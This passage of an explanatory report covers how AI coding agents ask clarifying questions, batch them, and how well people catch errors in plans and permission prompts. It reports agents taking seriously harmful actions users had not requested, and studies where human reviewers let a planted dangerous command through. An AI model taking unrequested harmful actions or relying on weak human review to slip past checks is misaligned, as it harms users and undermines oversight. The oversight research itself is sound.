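An agent that reads the old invoices first may find the tax numbers and not need to ask the owner. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find. DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, including about details they could have read in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but they obtained about the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers changed the meaning of the task description.

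But an agent can also infer the wrong answer from what it finds. If a few customers in the old database have no tax number, the agent may conclude that the owner doesn't mind missing tax numbers, when those entries were mistakes.

Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, saw this tendency when they ran *HiL-Bench* tasks in commercial coding products instead of a research program. Their instructions at first let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. When they replaced this with a rule that implicit answers in the code were not good enough, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 improved by about a fifth. The stricter rule alone did not help Codex with GPT-5.5, but combining it with a blunt warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask raised Codex's average from 0.5 questions to 4.7 and its success rate from 7% to 53%. Claude Code reached only 12% with the same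 combined instructions.

Such rules suit a benchmark in which the code never contains the answer and asking has no penalty. In ordinary work, an agent that refused to infer anything from existing code would ask its user questions the code already answers, such as how to indent.

Trinh and colleagues found that agents rarely used the products' own question tools, in some cases because the product discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation. The agents more often used an added tool that did the same job. Whether an agent stops to ask therefore depends on the product as well as the model. For example, GPT-5.5 asked early in the research program but explored more before asking in Codex.

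### More questions or better ones?

Pu and colleagues gave models the option to ask questions on the 285 incomplete tasks in *LHAW*: 100 that use software tools (MCP-Atlas), 85 office tasks (TheAgentCompany) and 100 code repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). The table shows how often each model asked and how much the option raised the share of tasks it solved, in percentage points.

| Model | Software tools | Office tasks | Code repairs |
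|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | asked in 97% of runs, +32 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31 | 48%, +7.1 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1 |

Three of the four models tested on code repairs hardly asked, which fits the *HiL-Bench* result that agents notice fewer gaps in code. They didn't always need to, because agents could infer the missing detail in 35 of the 100 repairs. But asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%.

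On the software-tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 with about half as many questions per run. Pu and colleagues measure efficiency as the gain per question, which can mislead when a model asks very few questions. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, but it asked in only 18% of runs and solved 36.5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest gains per question and solved 40.3%.

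Pu and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to look for faults in the runs that contained a question. The most common fault was a badly constructed question, usually one that combined several questions. The judge found this in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It found that the agent had misread the reply in 30% of GPT-5.2's runs and 13% of Opus 4.5's. It found bad timing in at most 4%, but a single run doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had asked earlier.

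A question can also be too specific for the person answering it. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know, while Llama asked questions such as whether any workarounds existed, which yielded little. The questions that worked best in *Ambig-SWE* were about what the software should do and exactly how it failed. The owner of the customer records can say whether a firm without a tax number belongs in the new database, but probably not whether the tax column should accept empty values.

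### Waiting for the answer and using it

None of these benchmarks tests how an agent handles a wait, because a program replies as soon as the agent asks. If the owner of the customer records takes three hours to reply, the agent has to keep track of which of its steps depend on the answer. It should also check whether anything has changed in the meantime. For example, an employee might have corrected ten of the 35 tax numbers in the old database, so the owner's answer would apply to only 25 firms.

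How well agents use an answer is easier to measure. In one experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask, so the results didn't depend on whether the models noticed that they needed to. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues from the summaries as from the full text. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama.

Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku got almost the same amount of information from their questions, yet Sonnet solved 40% of the issues and Haiku 27%. The more likely explanation is that Haiku was worse at programming, since both models came about equally close to the results they each achieved with full information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that using an answer well matters as much as getting it.

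Their observations of Qwen 3 Coder are better evidence of a failure at this step. When the simulated user told the model which files to change, it sometimes acknowledged the answer and then searched the code for the same files, as if following a fixed routine. It solved 52% of the issues when it had received file locations and 55% when it hadn't. The gap is small, and the model may have asked for locations on harder issues, but answering a question wastes the user's time if the answer saves the agent no work.

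### A second agent to look for gaps

An agent repairing code may not consider what it hasn't been told. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) therefore split the work between two agents. One explores and edits the code, while the other follows its progress and looks for missing information. They tested the pair on incomplete versions of the same kind of software issues that *Ambig-SWE* used.

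With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a developer's summary of the study, gives a lower limit of 54.8% with no questions and an upper limit of 70.4% with complete instructions. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the performance lost to missing information.

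According to the summary, the pair asked 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. This fits the earlier timing experiments, in which answers tended to lose value as work went on. But the two set-ups may also have asked about different things, so the late questions may not explain the whole difference.

With Claude, the pair was also selective, asking questions on 69% of the issues and averaging three questions on each. On the other 31%, it solved 77%, almost exactly the same as an agent that asked no questions, so it lost little by staying silent. These figures imply that the agent that asked no questions solved about 44% of the issues on which the pair did ask, while the pair solved 66% of them. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% overall, but it asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged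 almost nine on each, so a user might well prefer the pair with Claude.

Later work found that this method still misses a lot. *CONTRA* (October 2026) compared it with an approach that searches broadly for possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. Each method could ask up to five questions. With all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, *CONTRA* scored best at asking the necessary questions while avoiding the others, though these scores don't measure the quality of the finished programs.

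### Training, and the models of late 2026

Developers can also train a model to ask. *HiL-Bench* reports training Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by giving it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a planted gap and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. It got better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped it with code, and training on code helped it with database queries, so it had learned something more general than where gaps occur in databases.

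The reward adds 0.3 for a relevant question and subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant one. Leaving aside the final bonus, asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold is the same for a trivial gap and a disastrous one. This works here because every planted gap is critical, but a model for everyday use would need a reward that depends on how much each gap matters.

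Newer models do far better on *HiL-Bench*. The top three in its public ranking, as of 5 December 2026, are Muse Wonder 1.0 (80), Claude Fable 5.2 (77) and Grok 4.7 (76). GPT-6 Astra scores 65 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 for GPT-5.4. The scores are unlabeled, but they are probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 scores higher here than in the original paper, where its two results average 24%, so the models are best compared within the ranking.

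If the score is what it appears to be, the top models now do about as well when they have to ask as the April models did with complete information (77% to 87% across the two kinds of task). That would make the claim that no model comes close to its full ability when it has to ask out of date, at least for these tasks. The ranking doesn't give the new models' results with complete information, so we don't know how far they still fall short of those results when they have to ask. Some of the progress may be specific to the benchmark, since 200 of its 300 tasks are public.

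Models that are more capable in general aren't necessarily better at asking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly below Opus 4.7, and the small MiniMax M3.1 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra.

### How often Claude Code stops itself

The best real-world data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

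Some accounts combine these two findings. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, posted a summary on its website saying that Claude asks more than twice as often *as people interrupt it* on the most complex tasks. Anthropic's detailed text uses "more than twice" only to compare complex tasks with simple ones. The mix-up may have started with Anthropic's own list of findings, which has similar wording to the summary.

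Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both kinds of stop. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
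| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were explicitly to clarify an unclear request, although asking the user to choose between approaches can also clarify what they want. Another 11% were closer to permission prompts.

Anthropic interprets the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It warns that Claude may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. Complex tasks also take more steps, so Claude has more chances to ask, and the increase could occur even if its judgement were poor.

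The data don't include the questions Claude should have asked but didn't, though the right-hand side of the table gives a hint. Nearly a third of people's interruptions supplied context or corrections that Claude lacked. Claude could perhaps have asked for some of this instead of leaving a person to notice the gap. People also change how they watch and interrupt as they gain experience, so this share would probably differ between new and experienced users.

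## Collecting questions and asking them together

If the agent batches its questions, the owner of the customer records stops work once instead of three times. But until the answers arrive, the agent has to either put off the work that depends on them or guess.

### Before, during or after the work

The simplest form of batching is an opening set of questions. The agent reads the material, lists what's missing, and asks about everything on the list before it changes anything. The owner still remembers the job then and may not have started anything else. But like a plan, an opening set can't cover surprises such as the 35 firms with rejected tax numbers.

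An agent can also queue its questions while it works on parts of the task that the answers won't affect. It sends the queued questions at a set time, or when it has nothing left to do without the answers. This is harder than asking a set of questions at the start, because the agent has to know which steps each answer affects.

Finally, an agent can finish the job and then list its assumptions so the owner can correct them. It might tell the owner that it wrote dates with the day first, used the export with the later orders, and left the old records alone. The owner can check these choices against the finished database, which is easier than imagining the result beforehand.

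A guess belongs on that final list only if it is likely to cause little rework. If the agent is 95% sure about the date format, and changing it later would take ten minutes, the expected rework is half a minute. The expected rework for the guess about current customers was 24 minutes, so the agent should ask about that earlier. A deletion can't go on the list, because the owner would learn of it too late.

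People may also check the finished work less carefully if the agent has asked them questions. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who got clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the result and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were more likely to leave an error in place if it concerned something the model had asked about. An owner who told the agent to include people with service contracts may trust that it did. A line such as "I included 212 people with service contracts" would give the owner something to check.

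### What products offer

Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool sends up to four questions at once, each with two to four options, according to Anthropic. The developer's application can also let the user type a different answer, or dismiss the questions and write a general reply. Anthropic notes that no permission mode approves the tool automatically, so turning off most permission prompts doesn't make Claude answer its own questions.

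If the reply could take a long time, the developer can let the paused program exit and resume later from the saved session. This frees the computer, but the job makes no progress until then. The tool therefore lets Claude ask several questions together but doesn't queue them while it keeps working, so Claude would have to do any work that doesn't depend on the answers before calling the tool. Subagents, the helpers that Claude starts for parts of a job, can't use the tool. Their questions presumably have to go through the main agent, which could collect them.

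Other toolkits have copied the idea. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) presents a version for Java programs that works with several companies' models. In one example, a user asks which EU country to visit next, and the assistant asks about interests, season and budget before recommending anything. It can send another round if the answers raise new questions. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* also allows one or more questions per request. The tool that Gulati and colleagues gave their models took only one question per call.

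*Nexus* (2026) describes software for running agents that comes closer to a queue. A program can pause the part that is waiting for the user while its other operations continue. For example, it can retrieve past records while a confirmation request is open, but actions that need the user's consent have to wait until the user gives it. The background work is lost if the program crashes.

### How long to wait between batches

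Suppose the owner's agents together produce λ questions an hour, and the owner receives the questions in a batch every T hours. The owner loses K minutes per batch to leaving other work and getting back into it, however many questions the batch contains. Each question also holds up some of an agent's work while it waits, a loss counted as h minutes for every hour of waiting.

There are 1/T batches an hour, so interruptions cost K/T minutes an hour. If questions arrive evenly, the average question waits for half the interval, or T/2 hours. With λ questions an hour, waiting costs hλT/2. Together:

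hourly cost = K/T + hλT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −K/T² + hλ/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2K/(hλ))

Warehouse managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with a fixed charge per delivery in place of the interruption.

Take K = 10 minutes, λ = 4 questions an hour and h = 5 minutes. The best interval is √(20/20), or one hour:

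| When the owner gets the questions | Interruptions | Waiting | Total, in minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one at once | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Every half hour | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Every hour | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Every two hours | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Every four hours | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 |

An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the cost by only a quarter, so rough estimates of K, λ and h are good enough. But an interval four times the ideal length is worse than not batching.

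How much batching saves depends heavily on what K includes. In earlier examples, each question took ten minutes of the owner's time. If four of those minutes go on switching between tasks and six on reading and answering, batching can reduce only the switching time. The best interval then falls to 38 minutes, and the total loss is about 37 minutes an hour, compared with 40 for asking each question immediately.

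The value of h matters as much. Setting it at five minutes an hour is realistic only if the agents have plenty of other work. If each question stopped an agent whose time was worth as much as the owner's, h would be 60, and the loss would be 69 minutes an hour even at the best interval. In this model, batching beats asking each question immediately only if h is below λK/2, which is 20 minutes here.

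The formula also assumes that questions keep arriving while others wait. A single agent stops producing questions once it is stuck, so the formula suits an owner with several agents better than one agent on one job. A lone agent can usually send its questions together shortly before it runs out of work that doesn't depend on the answers. Answers also tend to lose value as more work is built on a guess, so h may rise the longer a question waits, which favours shorter intervals.

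### Urgent questions and irreversible steps

The average loss from waiting is a poor guide to a question that is far more urgent than the others. Suppose the agent has connected the firm's order page to the new database, and every order fails until the owner chooses a tax setting. If the firm loses the equivalent of 120 minutes' work for each hour this continues, holding the question half an hour for the next batch loses 60 minutes, while interrupting the owner at once loses ten.

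So the agent should ask a question before the next batch when the harm from each minute it waits, multiplied by the minutes left until that batch, is greater than K. It should then send the other waiting questions, since the owner has already had to stop work.

The formula also fails for an irreversible step, because the harm from waiting no longer grows steadily. The question about the old records can sit in the queue all day with little harm if the deletion waits too, so the agent has to link the question to the action and hold both.

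Sometimes the agent can't postpone an action until the owner answers. If the hosting company will erase the old database at noon, waiting until eleven for an answer does almost no harm, but waiting until just after noon may mean losing all the data. The agent then needs to ask by a deadline that leaves the owner time to reply, and assuming a fixed amount of harm per hour of delay can't replace that deadline.

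### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes two Codex agents that have paused to ask the same person a question at the same moment. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The paper's model treats the person's attention as shared by all the agents.

In that model, the best question to answer first can depend on which others are waiting, so scoring each question separately isn't enough to order the queue. Task A is the most urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer its question. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably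 find its own answer and leave the person free for C. This lowers the expected loss from 7.65 to 7.36, in the model's units.

The model also shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time. An agent that can withdraw a question after finding the answer itself loses less by asking early. In one example, with this option, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but the total loss falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, mainly because the job finishes sooner.

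The person in the model answers at most one question per period, so the model doesn't test batching. The paper leaves the more realistic case to future work, where someone checks in, answers several questions and stays available for a while. It does suggest that questions should be ready when such a session starts.

An agent that is collecting questions also has to consider how far its work will have progressed when the answers arrive. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012) studied a robot whose operator answers its questions after an unpredictable delay. They argue that the robot must choose its question and its interim work together, because the value of the reply depends on what the robot has done by then. If the owner usually takes an hour to reply, there is little point in asking about a step the agent will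 finish in ten minutes unless it postpones that step.

### When one answer changes the next question

Batching wastes questions when the agent can't know which ones matter until it has heard an earlier answer. Suppose the agent needs three yes-or-no answers about the former customers' records:

- Does the firm still need the records?
  - If yes: should they go into the new database?
    - If yes: should they appear in ordinary searches?
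    - If no: may I move them to an archive file?
  - If no: do any of them include invoices from the past seven years?
    - If yes: should I keep only those invoices?
    - If no: should I make a backup before deleting them?

An agent that asks one question at a time needs three questions, one at each level. An agent that has to send a single batch needs all seven, and four of the owner's answers will be useless. With d levels and a different question at every branching point, asking one at a time takes d questions and a single batch takes 2^d − 1, or 1,023 for ten levels.

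The single batch can still be quicker for the owner, because it interrupts them only once. There is also a compromise, in which the agent asks the first question together with both second-level questions, then sends the one third-level question that applies. The table gives the owner's total time in minutes, with ten minutes of switching per interruption:

| Method | Interruptions | Questions | 2 minutes per answer | 5 minutes per answer | 12 minutes per answer |
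|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | 3 | 3 | 36 | 45 | 66 |
| Two rounds | 2 | 4 | 28 | 40 | 68 |
| One batch | 1 | 7 | 24 | 45 | 94 |

A single batch is better when the questions are quick to answer, and asking in turn is better when they take longer. The table leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for replies. If each reply takes three hours to arrive, asking in turn delays the job by nine hours.

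A form that shows each question only when it applies would avoid most of this trade-off, since the owner would answer three questions in one sitting. AskUserQuestion takes a simple list of at most four questions, so the seven questions above wouldn't fit in one request. Anthropic suggests that developers build their own tools for multi-step forms. A branching form works only if the agent can write the later questions in advance. If the agent has to search the old invoices after the first answer, the owner must wait or come back. If the search is short, the agent may be able to ask a second round while the owner is still at the screen, which avoids most of the second interruption.

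### Choosing which questions to include

An agent that can interrupt only once has to choose its questions as a set. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for an agent that may ask about at most k things before it acts.

In their example, a robot has to reach a switch quickly but may change only what the user has explicitly allowed. The fastest route would dirty a carpet. Every other route requires opening a door, and some also require moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot first finds the best route for each combination of permissions and drops any question that could never affect its choice. The boxes matter only if it may open the door, so a robot with several chances to ask could start with the carpet and the door. A robot with one chance has to decide whether to ask about a box before it knows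 whether it may open the door.

The robot chooses which k questions to ask by minimising its maximum regret. For each set of k questions, it looks for the permissions under which another set would have improved its result the most. The size of that improvement is the set's maximum regret, and the robot asks the set with the smallest maximum regret.

Here is a made-up version for the customer records. The agent has a slow method that needs no permission. Taking the order page offline would save 40 minutes. Copying everything at once would save 60, but only if the agent may both pause invoicing and change the customer numbers. It can ask two questions:

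| Questions | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Order page and invoicing | The owner would refuse the first but allow the other two changes | 60 |
| Order page and customer numbers | The same | 60 |
| Invoicing and customer numbers | The owner would allow only taking the order page offline | 40 |

The agent should therefore ask about invoicing and customer numbers. If it had picked its questions one at a time, it would have started with the order page, because neither of the other two answers is useful without the other. But this criterion doesn't account for how likely each answer is. If the owner would almost certainly refuse to change the customer numbers, asking about the order page makes more sense.

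Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated floor plans with ten carpets each. It helped most when all ten carpets could affect the route and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even a random choice worked well. Choosing questions carefully therefore matters most when a batch has room for only some of them.

The agent must also choose which options to offer within a question. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) showed that an agent asking a single multiple-choice question loses nothing by offering only complete plans as options. It can start with the plan that looks best and then add whichever plan improves the set most. This gives at least 75% of the expected value of the best possible set when there are two options, and at least 68% when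 there are four. Because people may find complete plans hard to compare, the method then turns them into short examples of what the agent would do.

An agent that knows of no safe plan must instead find one or prove that none exists. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, looks for a way to do this while asking about as few side effects as possible. This goal favours asking one question at a time, because an early answer may make the remaining questions unnecessary.

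These methods rely on an exact model of the task, in which the agent knows every possible side effect and the user answers correctly. A language-model agent must list the possible questions itself and may leave out an important one.

### Holding messages back from people

The closest evidence on how people respond to batches comes from phone notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to one of four notification schedules for two weeks. An app delivered their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or never. Participants could still open any app to look for messages.

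| Measure | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocks | 57.3 | 50.0 | 37.2 | 46.0 |
| Felt interrupted (1–7) | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Stress (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Felt productive (1–7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

Three batches a day reduced stress and made people feel more productive, although they worried more about missing something. Hourly batches reliably reduced only the feeling of being interrupted. The paper's abstract reports lower productivity with three batches, and a later passage reports greater stress, but the averages show the opposite. All of these measures except the unlocks are self-reported. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they excluded the 31% of participants who completed too few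 surveys.

This is compatible with the one-hour interval in the earlier example because most phone notifications don't hold up any work. With the same K and λ, six hours would be the best interval if each hour a message waited wasted about eight seconds. That is plausible for news alerts, but too low for a question that is blocking an agent. The study is therefore stronger evidence that fewer interruptions feel better than it is for how often agents should ask.

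A much shorter delay may be enough to avoid a bad moment. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) studied bounded deferral, in which the software holds a message until a busy user is free, but never longer than a set limit. This differs from McFarlane's scheduled interruptions, which came at fixed times whatever the player was doing.

Researchers analysed three days of computer logs from 113 Microsoft employees, who had written their own rules for when they counted as busy. The logs contained 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds. They then compared two people's busy spells with a week of their email. Holding alerts for up to four minutes until the person was free would have cut the number that arrived during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other.

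Horvitz and colleagues treat the length of a spell as an upper limit on the wait, because a message can arrive partway through. But more messages arrive during long spells than short ones. With a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 52, a message that arrives at a random moment of busy time would wait (43² + 52²) / (2 × 43), or about 53 seconds, on average, which is still short. The more serious weakness is that nobody in the email analysis used the delay. A person who counts as free after 43 seconds may only have paused to think, and an alert could still break their concentration.

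An agent can use batching to reduce the number of interruptions and bounded deferral to move each one to a better moment. If each hour of delay wastes five minutes per question, holding a finished batch for up to four minutes wastes at most 20 seconds per question. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the length of the delay as a decision problem in which the software weighs late information against disruption.

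### Has anyone tested batches of agent questions?

No published experiment appears to have compared agents asking people the same questions one at a time with asking them in a batch. The closest studies are about how many questions to ask.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tested asking a batch of questions before work begins. A model wrote questions about an incomplete software issue, GPT-5 answered them as a simulated user, and a separate agent then repaired the code. Success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant or unusable answers, which cluttered the agent's instructions. They trained a small model to prefer questions that were useful and that a user could answer. It asked an average of 3.0 questions and led to a success rate of roughly 37%, about the same as when GPT-5 asked an average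 of 5.1. A batch can therefore be too long even when answering it takes none of a person's time, as in this simulation.

Asking one question at a time has a similar limit. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents handled airline and retail requests with a cap on how many questions they could ask. Raising the cap increased the success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but beyond 16 questions the agents took more steps without succeeding more often. The gap between 3 and 16 suggests that the right number of questions depends strongly on the task.

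*SWE-Clar* found that agents did better when they finished asking before they began to code, which supports asking questions at the start rather than during the work. But its agents could converse with the client, so the result doesn't show that they should have sent all their questions at once. Pu and colleagues' judge most often criticised questions that combined several requests. A batch should therefore list its questions separately, with a place to answer each one, as AskUserQuestion does.

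None of these studies measured how carefully real people answer a batch of questions. An owner who thinks about the first question may click through the fourth to get back to the invoices. Batching would then save time on interruptions but lead to a wrong answer.

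## Whether people catch mistakes when they approve plans and single steps

Plan approvals and permission prompts protect people only if those people read the request, notice the mistake and refuse. Someone in a hurry can click through an approval without reading it, as easily as they can a question, and may let the agent delete the wrong table.

### What a rejection rate can show

As of August 2026, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. They may well, but a rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch, because it also depends on how many requests are bad and how many good ones people reject.

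These made-up numbers show how little the two percentages settle:

| Per 1,000 requests | Bad requests | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, careful reader | 20 | 18 | 12 | 3% |
| Prompts, careless reader | 20 | 2 | 28 | 3% |
| Plans, careful reader | 200 | 160 | 230 | 39% |
| Plans, careless reader | 200 | 60 | 330 | 39% |

A careful reader of prompts could reject only 3% of them and catch 90% of the bad ones, while a careless reader of plans could reject 39% and catch 30% of the bad ones. Anthropic's figures are consistent with either kind of reader, because nobody has published what share of Claude's real prompts or plans are bad.

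People may also reject a good plan because they prefer another approach. For example, the owner might send back a sound plan for moving the customer records because they would rather import 50 customers first. Good commands give people less reason to object, since few people care how an agent lists a folder and most prompts concern harmless commands like that. A user may also reject a plan several times while refining it. A 39% rejection rate means about two rejections for every three approvals, which could be ordinary editing.

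The two figures also come from different situations. Claude Code users mostly see plans because they have chosen plan mode, so they have already decided that the plan is worth reading. The 3% covers only the prompts that people still get, and many of those who were tired of prompts no longer get them. By June 2026, about half of those using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

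*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things agents ask people to approve. But most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Researchers can measure what people catch only if they know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

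Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made that reviewer the default.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve one request after another. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had stayed as alert as those near the start, about 83% would still have approved the command. Perhaps they had learned to click through prompts in their own work, or didn't understand what the command would do.

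Another possible reason for the fall is that someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts reasonably expects the next one to be harmless, so reading it closely seems like a waste of time. A break would help a tired reader but wouldn't change that expectation. Anthropic also doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the switch, so the testers who had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been the fastest clickers.

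After 50 prompts, testers refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time. That is only slightly more often than Claude Code users refuse prompts in ordinary use, where they refuse 3% of all prompts, most of which are harmless. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so at the users' rate, about 32 of the 143 refusals would have happened regardless of what the prompt contained.

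The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful than usual. They worked in an environment built for the study, on projects that weren't their own, and may have assumed that nothing in it was worth protecting. The owner of the customer records, by contrast, would lose years of invoices. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made the testers more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result to justify changing the default.

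Evidence from real work is thinner. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. So people do let harmful actions through even when they have something at stake. We can't tell from this figure how often that happens, because it covers only flagged sessions and a model did the grading.

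Simon Willison, a developer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents in 2026, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions.

### Would a better prompt help?

Some mistakes don't show in the prompt, however carefully the person reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The study also analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. These counts don't show which problem is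 riskier, because nobody knows how many sessions ran each way without trouble.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra information helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

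Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a limit the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
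| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the rearranged version.

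Even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. A likely reason is that they expected unsafe requests, since their job was to review, they had no coding to get back to, and half the requests were unsafe.

Their results also show that the share of requests people reject depends strongly on how many are unsafe. With the short prompt, they rejected 27% of all requests. If they had judged safe and unsafe requests just as accurately but only one request in 100 had been unsafe, they would have rejected about 9%.

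Fuller prompts take longer to read. Fifty decisions take 14 minutes at 16 seconds each and 28 minutes at 33 seconds each. The volunteers also found the two fullest versions much more demanding. An agent can reasonably ask for that much attention before it deletes the old customer records, but not before every command.

### When a wrong plan looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most complete experiment on people who review plans, check single steps, or do both. Its 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Nine people in a pilot rated how risky the tasks felt. The three high-risk tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The low-risk ones were setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

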